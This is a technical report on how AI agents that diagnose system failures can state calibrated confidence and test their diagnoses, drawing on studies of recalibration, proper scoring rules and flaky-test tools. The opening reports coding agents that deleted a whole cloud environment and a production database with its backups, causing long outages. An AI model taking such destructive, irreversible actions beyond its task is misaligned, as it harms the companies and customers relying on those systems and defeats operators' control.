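- **AWS, December 2025.** Engineers asked Kiro to fix a minor bug in a tool for checking cloud costs. According to Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*, it deleted and recreated the whole environment, which caused a 13-hour outage, mostly in parts of mainland China. Amazon blames human error. Kiro may have understood the bug perfectly well and chosen a drastic remedy.
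- **PocketOS, April 2026.** A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted a rental-management company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The agent was not investigating an incident.

*A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) describes how some systems failed in November 2026 because of patches for security flaws that AI had found. A correct finding can therefore still lead to an outage if the repair goes wrong.

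None of these accounts clearly shows an agent misdiagnosing a failure and then causing an outage by acting on that diagnosis. Such a case may exist without being public, because companies rarely publish their agents' reasoning and a workaround that hides a fault may never be noticed.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, eventually expects a serious case in which agents fail to repair a complex incident, make it worse, and bring engineers in late. The engineers would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents changed, perhaps while the agents are still changing things.

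In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) worries that engineers will also be out of practice by then, because agents will have handled the routine incidents that used to train them. Kalache predicts that the average incident will end sooner but complex ones will take much longer. Kalache works for Rootly, which helped build a training simulator for engineers, and so has a commercial interest in such training. Both forecasts are plausible, but neither author offers measurements.

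### The case for acting first

Reliability engineers usually restore service before they can fully explain a failure. Chen and colleagues say root cause analysis is "not on the critical path of mitigation" and that engineers typically do it afterwards. Engineers can move work away from a faulty machine without knowing which part has failed, or undo a recent change without knowing what was wrong with it. Palcuie similarly advises trying a rollback, if it is easy, and seeing whether the errors fall.

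This is a strong argument when customers are losing service. If confirming a diagnosis takes an hour, checkouts keep failing for that hour, while a useless rollback may waste only a few minutes. The argument is weaker for an intermittent failure, because most checkouts still work and there is more time to collect evidence. A rollback is also less informative in that case, since the errors may decrease on their own.

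Early action is safer when it can be undone. Stratus records the system's state before it runs a batch of up to 20 commands. If a severity score that counts alerts, breaches of service targets and lost capacity is higher afterwards, Stratus undoes the whole batch. It refuses commands it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

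Chen and colleagues tested how much undoing failed repairs helped Stratus, running on GPT-4o, with 13 repair problems from another benchmark, AIOpsLab. Stratus solved two problems when it could try only one plan, three when it could try again without undoing its earlier changes, and nine when it could undo them first. The sample is small, but the result suggests that changes left over from failed repairs can make a system harder to fix.

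Undo works less well for intermittent failures. Stratus keeps a batch of changes if the severity score is no higher than before. If it makes a useless change during a burst of timeouts and the burst then ends, the score falls and the change stays. It could also undo a good repair because an unrelated burst began a minute later. Some effects can't be reversed at all, such as messages already sent to another company or evidence lost in a restart.

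Amazon's Kiro team limits the risk by having its agent investigate and recommend an action, then letting an engineer decide whether to take it. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, so the team can put controls on the rest without slowing most of the work. These measures protect the system from the agent's mistakes, but an engineer woken at night may still approve a wrong answer that the agent states confidently.

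### How confident should an agent be before it acts?

The cost of a mistake determines how much confidence an action needs. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right. Let B be the minutes of downtime that the action saves if the diagnosis is right, and C the minutes it adds if the diagnosis is wrong. On average, acting saves

p × B − (1 − p) × C

minutes. This is positive when p is greater than C / (B + C), so that fraction is the threshold for acting.

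Suppose a correct repair would save 60 minutes and a mistaken one would add 20. Attempting the repair saves time on average only if its chance of being correct is above 20/80, or 25%. If a mistake would add 240 minutes, perhaps because the agent has to restore a database afterwards, that threshold rises to 240/300, or 80%.

An agent that always reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time will act in both situations. When a mistake wastes 20 minutes, the agent expects to save 52 minutes but saves 28 on average. Acting is still the right decision, because 60% is well above the threshold. When a mistake wastes 240 minutes, the agent expects to save 30 minutes but loses 60 on average. It would not have acted in this case if it had reported 60% confidence.

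Overconfidence leads this agent to the wrong decision only when the threshold is between 60% and 90%. With B at 60 minutes, this happens when a mistake wastes between 90 and 540 minutes. If a mistake wastes less time than that, the agent is right to act despite its overconfidence, and if it wastes more, even 90% confidence is too low to justify acting.

The agents in the next table each diagnose 100 incidents and get 60 right, as in the earlier calibration example. Each acts whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold.

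| Stated confidence | Minutes saved if a mistake costs 20 | Minutes saved if a mistake costs 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 2,800 | −6,000 |
| Always 60% | 2,800 | 0 |
| 90% for the better half, 30% for the rest | 2,800 | 1,500 |

Calibration prevents the loss of 6,000 minutes, but an agent that always says 60% never acts when mistakes waste a lot of time, so it saves none. The last agent does better because it can also tell its stronger diagnoses from its weaker ones. It acts on 50 incidents and gets 45 right. When mistakes waste little time, all three agents do equally well because they all act every time.

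C is easy to underestimate when a failure is intermittent. Suppose a restart at the shop wastes 20 minutes if the diagnosis is wrong, but also wipes out the evidence of the leak, and the delay leads to another 220 minutes of failed checkouts during the next sale. C is then 240 minutes instead of 20, and the threshold for restarting rises from 25% to 80%. If an engineer saves the evidence first and keeps the investigation open, most of that extra lost time is avoided, and restarting at 60% confidence is reasonable again.

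The formula also assumes that an action helps only if the diagnosis is right. SREGym's results show that this is often untrue, especially for generic remedies. For a restart, the agent should compare the threshold with the probability that restarting will restore service, which may be much higher than the probability that it has found the cause. An agent could be 85% confident that a restart will end the current timeouts but only 40% confident that it knows why they happen. If it reports only the 85%, an engineer may restart the service, see it recover, and close the case.

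## How can an agent be made to state calibrated confidence?

Developers can usually bring an agent's average confidence close to its success rate. Making its confidence higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones is harder. The methods range from rewording the question, which takes almost no effort, to training on hundreds of past investigations with known outcomes. None of the experiments below compared intermittent failures with constant ones, so the effects of intermittency described here are inferences from how each method works.

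### Asking for numbers, rival causes and errors

An engineer who reads that a leak is "very likely" the cause can't tell whether that means 70% or 95%, and can't check the phrase against a record of past diagnoses. A number solves both problems, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) treats "almost certain" and "90% confident" as two ways for a model to state the same belief, and describes such statements as often overconfident.

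Stated confidence can also be too coarse to be useful. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026), a small model scored its own answers to 10,705 questions, most of them about a passage of text. It used only eight different scores, which looked well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.07, but barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

An agent could instead divide its confidence among several causes. For the shop's timeouts, it might give 40% to a connection leak, 25% to Tuesday's release, 15% to an overloaded database and 20% to "something else". The shares must add up to 100%, so the agent can't raise one without lowering another. It needs the "something else" entry because the true cause may not be among those it named, as with some of the flaky failures at TELUS.

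This format suits intermittent failures because the same record of passes and failures often fits several causes. It also helps an engineer see which rival cause to rule out next. The argument for it comes from probability theory, though, and none of the studies cited here tested whether it improves the calibration of diagnoses.

More evidence supports telling the agent to look for errors. In the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, the ordinary reviewer read a finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. With a different prompt, the reviewer was told to find bugs, missing cases and other problems before estimating.

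| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

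One patch that failed was supposed to add an identifier to a library website's search results. It put the identifier on the list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer thought this looked sensible and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that the function that builds the response would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

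The prompt that asked models to search for bugs gave the best calibration of those Kaddour and colleagues compared, but it cost about twice as much per patch ($0.52 instead of $0.23). All three models were still overconfident, and their Brier scores of 0.26 to 0.51 were worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always stating 50% confidence.

The search lowered the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer's estimates almost equally on successful and failed patches, by 11 and 12 percentage points. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successful patches and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18, which suggests that the search uncovered some real flaws. But with only 100 tasks, the gap between successful and failed patches is not statistically significant for either Claude or Gemini.

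The equivalent instruction for a diagnosis would be to look for observations that contradict the proposed cause. This might have helped the SREGym agents that blamed memory despite seeing a failed login. But it might have no effect, since Kim and colleagues found that warning an agent about common pitfalls did not stop it from making the same mistakes.

The method probably works less well for intermittent failures. A reviewer can follow code to a definite flaw, such as the missing identifier, but for an intermittent failure the reviewer may find only general objections, such as a short record or a gap in the logs. These objections apply equally to right and wrong diagnoses, so they would lower confidence in both. That would reduce overconfidence without helping an engineer choose which diagnoses to trust.

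### PACE-LM: a separate judge with past incidents

A second model can estimate confidence without any access to the inner workings of the agent that made the diagnosis. PACE-LM, which Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Illinois published in 2023, used GPT-4 in this role. It works in four steps:

1. **Retrieve past incidents.** A search picks the past incidents whose descriptions most resemble the new one, about 15 on average, along with their recorded causes.
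2. **Score the evidence.** GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether those incidents contain enough information to judge the new one. It then answers yes or no several times for each analysis, and the share of "yes" answers is the sufficiency score.
3. **Score the proposed cause.** GPT-4 writes analyses of the cause, considering whether it contains false information, whether past incidents support it and whether it is detailed enough to guide an engineer. It rates the cause after each analysis, and the method averages the ratings.
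4. **Convert both scores into a probability.** An optimisation step finds the conversion that gives the lowest ECE on a set of incidents with known causes.

The researchers used 98,308 incidents for retrieval, 2,000 to fit the conversion and 3,000 to test it. They applied the method to root causes proposed by several models, all now far out of date. The best, GPT-4, was right in 43.4% of cases.

| Source of the root causes | Correct | ECE, full method | ECE without the sufficiency score | ECE without the sufficiency score or the fitted conversion |
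|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 8,000 tokens of past incidents | 43.4% | 0.082 | 0.157 | 0.261 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 3,896 tokens | 22.3% | 0.053 | 0.156 | 0.355 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 3 incidents | 23.7% | 0.084 | 0.192 | 0.327 |
| Text-DaVinci-003, 3,896 tokens | 30.5% | 0.072 | 0.189 | 0.395 |
| Text-DaVinci-003, 3 incidents | 25.6% | 0.081 | 0.219 | 0.459 |

Dropping the sufficiency score roughly doubled or tripled the ECE. When the past incidents offered little relevant evidence, GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones, and the sufficiency score allowed the conversion to correct for this. GPT-4 also had to write an analysis first, because without that step it called the evidence insufficient in most cases, however much there was.

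Reporting 43%, the overall success rate, for every GPT-4 diagnosis would also have produced a low ECE, so a check by human raters is more persuasive. The raters judged 86% of GPT-4's diagnoses with confidence between 80% and 100% to be clearly or very similar to the recorded cause. That is about twice the overall success rate, although different graders produced the two figures.

The weakest part of the study is how the researchers determined which diagnoses were correct. Human labels were too expensive, so they had GPT-4 compare each proposed cause with the recorded one and rate their similarity from 1 to 3. They averaged 512 ratings per diagnosis and counted an average of 2.3 or more as correct, a cut-off chosen to match human labels on a separate set. GPT-4 supplied both the confidence and the labels used to check it. If it rated causes as similar because they shared a symptom, as the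 similarity measures in CloudIR-Bench did, its confidence would be too high and too many diagnoses would be labelled correct, so the ECE would still look good. The human check covered only the most confident group.

Retrieval may return misleading precedents for intermittent failures, because a description such as "some requests time out" fits incidents with many different causes. If the retrieved incidents have different recorded causes, a good judge should give a low sufficiency score. But the recorded causes may match because earlier investigators made the same mistake, and the judge will then give a high score that isn't justified. For a rare fault, there may be no relevant incident to retrieve.

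The later *TriCalRAG* study (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) also gave models similar past incidents with known outcomes, but asked them whether five lines of a log showed an anomaly. The past incidents raised Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score from 0.57 to 0.70. Two standard corrections for a model's bias towards one answer did not consistently help. The models also wrote root-cause explanations, but the study did not score them, so it doesn't test confidence in a diagnosis. Five lines can also miss evidence spread across the log, which would be a greater problem for a fault that leaves traces hours apart.

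### Agreement between repeated runs

Another method is to run the agent several times and measure how often it names the same cause. If it blames the connection leak in eight of ten runs, its confidence in that cause is 80%. This requires no record of past outcomes, but ten runs use ten times as much compute as one. It also requires a rule for deciding when two answers match. "The database ran out of connections" and "cancelled orders never return their connection" describe the same incident, but only the second identifies the fault.

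Agreement between runs is strong evidence for a diagnosis only if the runs make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of five runs has a 60% chance of being right, and every wrong run names the same wrong cause. If the runs are independent, all five will be right 7.8% of the time and all five will be wrong 1.0% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 88% of cases. But if the evidence in 60% of incidents leads every run to the right cause, and the evidence in the other 40% leads every run to the same wrong one, the runs will always agree but be right only 60% of the time.

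The second pattern is a risk. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* that answers to the same prompt often share mistakes. According to Lin and colleagues, agents that share a base model or a source of retrieved information can also reproduce each other's errors. Runs can also agree when the evidence is ambiguous. In the TELUS address-lookup example, where 60% of similar cases were network faults, every run may sensibly choose the network. Agreement is then 100%, even though only 60% confidence is justified.

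Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. In the coding study, when all three models made the same prediction before work began, they were usually wrong. When reviewers searched for bugs, the models agreed on about half as many tasks, but were right about three times as often when they did agree (38%). Disagreement can therefore be a useful sign of weak evidence, even when agreement proves little.

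Some developers train models to state confidence that matches how consistent their answers are. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* calls this faithfulness and distinguishes it from correctness. A faithful agent that gives the same wrong answer every time will report high confidence in it.

Intermittent failures complicate the method further, because an agent run repeatedly on a live system may get different evidence each time. Lin and colleagues point out that differences between an agent's runs reflect both the model's uncertainty and randomness in its environment. Suppose two of ten runs happen during a burst of timeouts, and the agent finds the leak. In the other eight, the service looks healthy and the agent blames a low memory limit. The majority answer is wrong because the agent had worse evidence in those eight runs.

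All ten runs may also miss the failure. If the shop has five timeouts a day at random moments, ten separate five-minute investigations have only a 16% chance of coinciding with any of them. Running the agent repeatedly on stored telemetry from a burst avoids that problem and measures how consistently it interprets the same evidence, but every run will lack whatever the telemetry didn't record.

### Recalibrating the numbers an agent already gives

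Developers can correct an agent's stated confidence without changing the agent. They collect past diagnoses with known outcomes and fit a curve that converts each level of stated confidence into how often the agent was right at that level. Two common methods are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never slopes downwards.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas searching for bugs gave an ECE of 0.30. But the original estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones, so the corrected estimates were probably close to 35% for almost every patch.

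Dey and colleagues explain this limit by dividing the Brier score of a recalibrated number into three parts:

Brier score = unavoidable randomness + differences hidden by the number + error in the conversion

Recalibration replaces each confidence level an agent reports with a more accurate one, so it cannot distinguish between failures reported at the same level. Suppose 75% of the failures an agent diagnoses are constant and 25% are intermittent. The agent correctly diagnoses 95% of the constant ones and 35% of the intermittent ones, and always reports 80% confidence. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated on the full record, but it is overconfident by 45 percentage points on intermittent failures. Reporting 95% for constant failures and 35% for intermittent ones would improve its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09. No recalibration curve can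 make that change, because the agent reports 80% for both kinds.

Developers could instead fit separate corrections for constant and intermittent failures, which they can usually tell apart with a few reruns. But collecting enough cases is difficult. With only 30 past intermittent failures, a success rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

The usual corrections keep diagnoses in the same order of confidence, apart from ties. An engineer who always checks the ten least confident diagnoses will therefore check the same ones as before. Dey and colleagues found that a better Brier score did not always lead to better decisions about which answers to review.

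A correction can become outdated when the agent changes. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark for stated confidence, found that accuracy and calibration can diverge substantially between model families. A team that switches to a more accurate model should therefore check the new model's calibration before reusing the old correction.

### Learning from the whole investigation

A calibrator can better separate right answers from wrong ones if it uses more than the final confidence. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, January 2026) introduced such a method. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. The calibrator summarises these probabilities from every step of an agent's work in 48 features. The features describe how the probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, what they were at the start and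 end, and how long the work took. A logistic regression then learns from past runs how to combine the features into a probability of success.

The calibrator is a simple model because outcomes are expensive to collect. When trained on 100 to 400 runs, larger neural networks made bigger errors on average and were less consistent. The table compares the agent's stated confidence with the version of the calibrator that keeps only the most useful features.

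| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The calibrator was also clearly better at separating successes from failures on SimpleQA and GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration improved greatly, but the calibrator was hardly any better at separating successes from failures, so it probably learned mainly that the agent usually failed.

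The calibrators transferred well only between some tasks. One trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, which was slightly better than the ECE of one trained on HotpotQA itself. But a calibrator trained on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.031 for one trained on that exam. A calibrator trained on seven benchmarks together had an ECE of 0.118 on an eighth, GAIA. One trained on GAIA itself had a higher ECE (0.142) but separated successes from failures better.

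A calibrator trained on constant faults could give low confidence to the most careful investigations of intermittent ones. Long runs and hesitation may be signs of failure when the evidence is always available, but a good investigation of an intermittent fault may have to be long, because the agent has to wait for the next burst or repeat a test many times.

The method also needs token probabilities, which are often unavailable for commercial models, according to *ConfidenceBench*. Alves and Vermeersch tested two other kinds of trained scorer. One uses the model's internal state and had an AUROC of about 0.88, while the model's own scores were close to guessing. The other uses only the question, the source passage and the answer, so it works with any model. Its AUROC was 0.80.

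The scorer that reads the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.22, much worse than the 0.07 for the model's own scores. It is still the better starting point, because recalibration can correct the level of its scores. But the evidence comes from one small model, and almost all the questions were of one kind. On 164 questions of a different kind, the scorer did no better than asking the model to judge its answer.

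### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Developers can also train the agent itself to state better probabilities, but the result depends on the reward. If a correct diagnosis earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, the agent's stated confidence doesn't affect its reward, so training doesn't encourage it to state that confidence honestly. This reward also discourages abstaining, since a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than saying the cause is unknown. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, cites evidence that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can make calibration worse.

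A proper scoring rule is a reward that is highest on average when the agent reports its true probability. The Brier score can serve as one. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

1 − (c − Y)²

If the diagnosis has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when c = p. The table shows the average reward for a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right. The middle column uses the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square.

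| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | 1 minus the distance | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent rewarded for minimizing the distance between its stated confidence and the outcome does best by claiming certainty. Squaring the distance penalizes large errors heavily enough that the agent no longer gains by exaggerating its confidence.

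If developers use the Brier reward alone, an agent that gives a useless diagnosis with 0% confidence earns the full point, just like an agent that is certain and right. Adding a point for each correct diagnosis fixes this. If an agent accurately states its chance of being right, p, its average reward is then p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p², which increases with p.

### Training confidence on eventual success

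*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, October 2026) used a combined reward of this kind. The agent, running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, played ALFWorld, a text game about completing household tasks. At each step it stated the probability that it would eventually complete the task. It tried each training task six times, and the final result of each attempt counted as the outcome for every step in that attempt.

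Hathidara trained the agent with four versions of the reward. The ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts lasted longer. The Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but an agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have scored 0.054.

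The agent learned more than its average success rate. Training raised the AUROC of its confidence in the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The 10% of early steps with the highest confidence led to success 56 to 66% of the time, up from 49% before training. But the agent had mostly become better at recognising difficult tasks, and was no better at predicting which of its attempts at the same task would succeed. In another game, TextWorld, training did improve these predictions in the first few steps.

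If the same happened in diagnosis, training could teach an agent to be less confident about intermittent failures in general without teaching it to notice when a particular investigation of the shop's timeouts had gone wrong. The agent would also need to see enough intermittent failures in training to learn that they are harder to diagnose.

Hathidara compared six rewards in a separate test on recorded runs of a shopping task. All gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, including the distance reward, which is not a proper scoring rule. This doesn't contradict the argument for proper rules, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values and can be high even when every value is exaggerated.

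### A comparison with counting steps

Lin and colleagues (August 2026) compared several of the less compute-intensive methods on the same agent runs: stated confidence before and after isotonic recalibration, and the product of the agent's confidence in each step. Their baseline predicted success only from the number of steps taken so far. The models answered HotpotQA questions, usually in about three steps, or played ALFWorld for up to 50 steps. Each table cell gives the ECE followed by the AUROC.

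| Task and model | Stated confidence | Recalibrated confidence | Product of step confidences | Step count alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 / 0.59 | 0.028 / 0.59 | 0.084 / 0.63 | 0.046 / 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 / 0.53 | 0.008 / 0.55 | 0.193 / 0.73 | 0.021 / 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 / 0.29 | below 0.001 / 0.50 | 0.093 / 0.66 | 0.009 / 0.77 |

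Recalibration was the most dependable way to match average confidence to the success rate, but it did little to separate successes from failures. Llama's AUROC of 0.29 means it was usually more confident when it was going to fail. After recalibration, the system reported nearly the same low probability every time.

Counting steps worked well in ALFWorld because failed attempts tended to use up the 50 steps. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same HotpotQA questions, the step count was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the model's stated confidence did better. Gemini was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.248.

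Every model became more overconfident late in its runs. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's estimates were about 10 percentage points too low in the early steps and 29 points too high in the late ones. A correction fitted to all the steps fixed the average but left the late estimates about as overconfident as before. Developers should therefore fit a diagnosing agent's correction to the confidence it reports with its final diagnosis, since that is the number people will act on.

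Lin and colleagues present these results to demonstrate how to evaluate confidence, not to rank methods. They did not test agreement between runs or the calibrator by Zhang, Xiong and Wu. The results still give developers good reason to recalibrate their agent's confidence and to check that any more elaborate method beats a simple step count on that agent's work.

Both the step count and the product of step confidences could mislead when failures are intermittent. If an agent repeats a connection test 60 times and is 99% confident in each step, the product is only 55%. An agent that ran the test once would get 99% despite having much weaker evidence.

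### When silence counts as success

Recalibration, trained calibrators and outcome-based rewards all require knowing whether past diagnoses were right. In a text game, the outcome is known when the game ends. Lin and colleagues list late and hard-to-verify outcomes among the general difficulties of evaluating agents on long tasks. Rare intermittent faults make verification even harder, because a wrong diagnosis looks right until the next failure.

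Suppose an agent diagnoses 100 faults, each of which causes failures at random times, on average once every ten days. Engineers make a repair based on each diagnosis. Forty diagnoses are right and those repairs work, while the other 60 repairs do nothing. The team records a diagnosis as correct if no failure occurs during a fixed waiting period after the repair.

| Waiting period | Wrong diagnoses with no new failure | Diagnoses recorded as correct |
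|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30 | 70 |
| 14 days | 15 | 55 |
| 30 days | 3 | 43 |

If the team waits only a week, an agent trained on these records will learn to report 70% confidence when its true success rate is 40%. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards honest predictions of the recorded outcome even when the record is wrong.

Leaving a case open until the answer is definite creates the opposite error. After a week, 30 of the failures have returned, so the team knows those diagnoses were wrong, but it can't yet confirm any of the right ones. An agent trained only on the settled cases would learn that it is always wrong.

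If the team knows how often each fault used to cause a failure, it can correct the overall success rate without waiting. Let s be the share of cases with no new failure and q the chance that a useless repair would be followed by silence for the same period. The share of repairs that worked is then

(s − q) / (1 − q)

After a week, s is 0.70 and q is about 0.50, so the estimate is 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%, which is correct. The formula doesn't show which 40 repairs worked, and it needs an accurate q. If the failures come in bursts, a quiet week is more likely than the average rate implies. If the true q were 0.65, 79 cases would stay quiet, and a team that still assumed 0.50 would estimate a success rate of 58%.

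The formula also counts a diagnosis as correct whenever the repair works. SREGym showed that agents sometimes restore a system after misdiagnosing it, so diagnoses could be correct less often than the formula estimates.

Planted faults avoid the wait because the experimenters already know the cause. A team could plant intermittent faults in a test system and collect hundreds of labelled diagnoses in a few days. But planted faults may differ from real ones, and a calibrator trained on them could then transfer as badly as the one trained on multiple-choice questions and applied to Humanity's Last Exam. The team would still need the slower production outcomes to check whether the agent's confidence matches its accuracy on real failures.

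## How should a diagnosis be tested and reported before it is accepted?

The best test of a diagnosis is to change the suspected cause and see whether the failure rate changes with it. Such an experiment can show which events the failure depends on, whereas a record of past failures shows only which events happened together. The agent should then report what it observed separately from what it inferred, so that an engineer can see how much of the diagnosis the test supports.

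### What an experiment can separate

Test code and logs often reveal no cause, as Gültekin and colleagues found, and even a much more detailed record may suggest too many possible causes. In *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, Fariha, Nath and Meliou (2020) studied six applications that failed intermittently on identical input. One used Npgsql, a library that connects programs to a database. They recorded 50 successful and 50 failed runs of one Npgsql test and found 14 behaviours, such as a function throwing an error, that appeared in every failed run and in no successful one. Only three of the 14 were part of the chain of events that led to the crash.

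To find those three, the researchers' tool reran the test while forcing some of the behaviours to match a successful run, for example by delaying a thread or making two threads take turns. If the crash stopped, at least one of the altered behaviours was necessary for it. If the crash still happened, the tool discarded the altered behaviours. After five rounds, the tool had an explanation that matched the developer's. Two threads were using the same counter at once, so one of them read past the end of a list, and the program didn't handle the resulting error.

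| Application | Behaviours found only in failed runs | Part of the causal chain | Rounds of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Program using the message queue Kafka | 72 | 5 | 17 |
| Program using the database Azure Cosmos DB | 64 | 7 | 15 |
| Microsoft network controller | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| Microsoft build and test platform | 25 | 3 | 10 |
| Microsoft health-reporting module | 93 | 10 | 40 |

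The three Microsoft applications had been failing for several months without their developers finding the exact cause. The developers later confirmed the tool's explanations.

The method has limits that would matter at the online shop. It considers only behaviours that appear in every failed run, so if a connection leak and a bad disk each caused some of the timeouts, it would discard both. It also avoids interventions that could have side effects. For example, a tool can safely force a function to return its usual answer if the function only looks up an average salary, but if the function is meant to update a salary, forcing it to return "success" without making the change may cause other parts of the program to fail.

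Some systems "verify" a diagnosis without intervening. *Hypothesize-Then-Verify* (Zhang, 2026) describes one that drafts candidate causes and then checks them, and reports results on a recorded dataset. Such a check can rule out a cause that contradicts the record, but it can't distinguish between two causes that would have left the same record.

### Making the failure more frequent, then stopping it

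The disappearance of a rare failure after a fix is weak evidence for the diagnosis. If 5% of runs fail and runs are independent, it takes 59 clean runs in a row before the probability of getting them by chance falls below 5%. If the agent can strengthen the suspected cause until 80% of runs fail, and then removes it, two clean runs are about as convincing, because they would happen by chance only 4% of the time (0.2²).

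In the strongest test, the agent strengthens the suspected cause and checks that failures become more frequent, then removes it, keeps everything else the same, and checks that the failures stop. Repeating the two conditions several times in random order helps rule out other changes as the explanation, such as the build-up of leftover files that made three Java tests start failing around their 51st run.

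The first step alone can mislead the agent. Any service will time out if it has too few database connections, so cutting the shop's limit from fifty to five would cause timeouts even if a bad disk had caused the real ones. The agent also needs evidence that the same condition was present when customers' requests failed, such as telemetry showing few free connections at those times.

### Forcing the timing of threads

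When a failure depends on timing, the order of events that causes it may almost never occur in ordinary runs. *Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that controls this order in Java programs. The tool adds locks at the points where threads coordinate, lets the threads through one at a time, and tries many different orders. The researchers ran it on 2,664 existing tests from three mature projects (Apache Kafka, Apache Lucene and Google Guava) and found 18 bugs, which can make 371 of the tests fail. Some of the bugs were already known, but developers had been unable to reproduce them.

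Fray runs threads only in orders that the original program allows, so any failure it finds could also happen in normal use. However, it may not be the failure that customers saw. Fray doesn't control timers, random numbers or the network, so it can miss failures that depend on them.

Once Fray has found a failure, it can replay the same order of threads, as long as nothing else in the program varies. An older tool, rr, records whole runs of Linux programs for replay. An agent can then examine one failure repeatedly instead of waiting for the next. But someone has to capture the failure first, and Fariha and colleagues warn that heavy recording can disturb the timing of threads and make the failure even rarer. A replay also repeats only one run, so it shows how the failure unfolded but not whether it depended on a suspected cause. To learn that, the agent has to change something and run the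 program again.

rr can also try to provoke failures by shuffling the priorities of threads. On 53 programs with known bugs, Fray found 77% more of the bugs than rr did in this mode. Li and colleagues explain that rr also varies the threads that Java uses for its own housekeeping, which gives it far more orders to search.

### Shuffling test order and unspecified results

Changing the order of tests can expose failures caused by files or settings left by earlier tests. *iDFlakies* (Lam, Oei and colleagues, 2019) runs tests in random orders. When a test fails, the tool repeats both the order that failed and the original order. If the test fails again in the first and passes in the second, the tool labels it order-dependent. In 683 Java projects, it found 422 flaky tests and labelled about half of them order-dependent.

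One repeat was not always enough. The tool rechecked a fifth of the later failures of tests it had already labelled, and 29 tests first labelled order-dependent gave varying results even in the same order. The label also doesn't identify which earlier test left something behind, and the method can't find causes outside the test suite, such as a slow production database.

Other failures come from relying on behaviour that a programming language doesn't specify. Java's documentation doesn't promise any order for the items in a set, for instance, but a given version of Java usually returns them in the same order. Code that relies on that order may fail after an upgrade. NonDex, a tool released in 2016, deliberately shuffles such results. When a test fails, it repeats the test with shuffling switched on for only half of the relevant calls, and keeps halving until it finds the call responsible.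 In *NonDex*, Gyori, Lambeth and colleagues report that this search narrowed 74 of 75 failures to a single call, from as many as 9,710 candidates. It also revealed that the researchers had earlier misdiagnosed one failure by hand.

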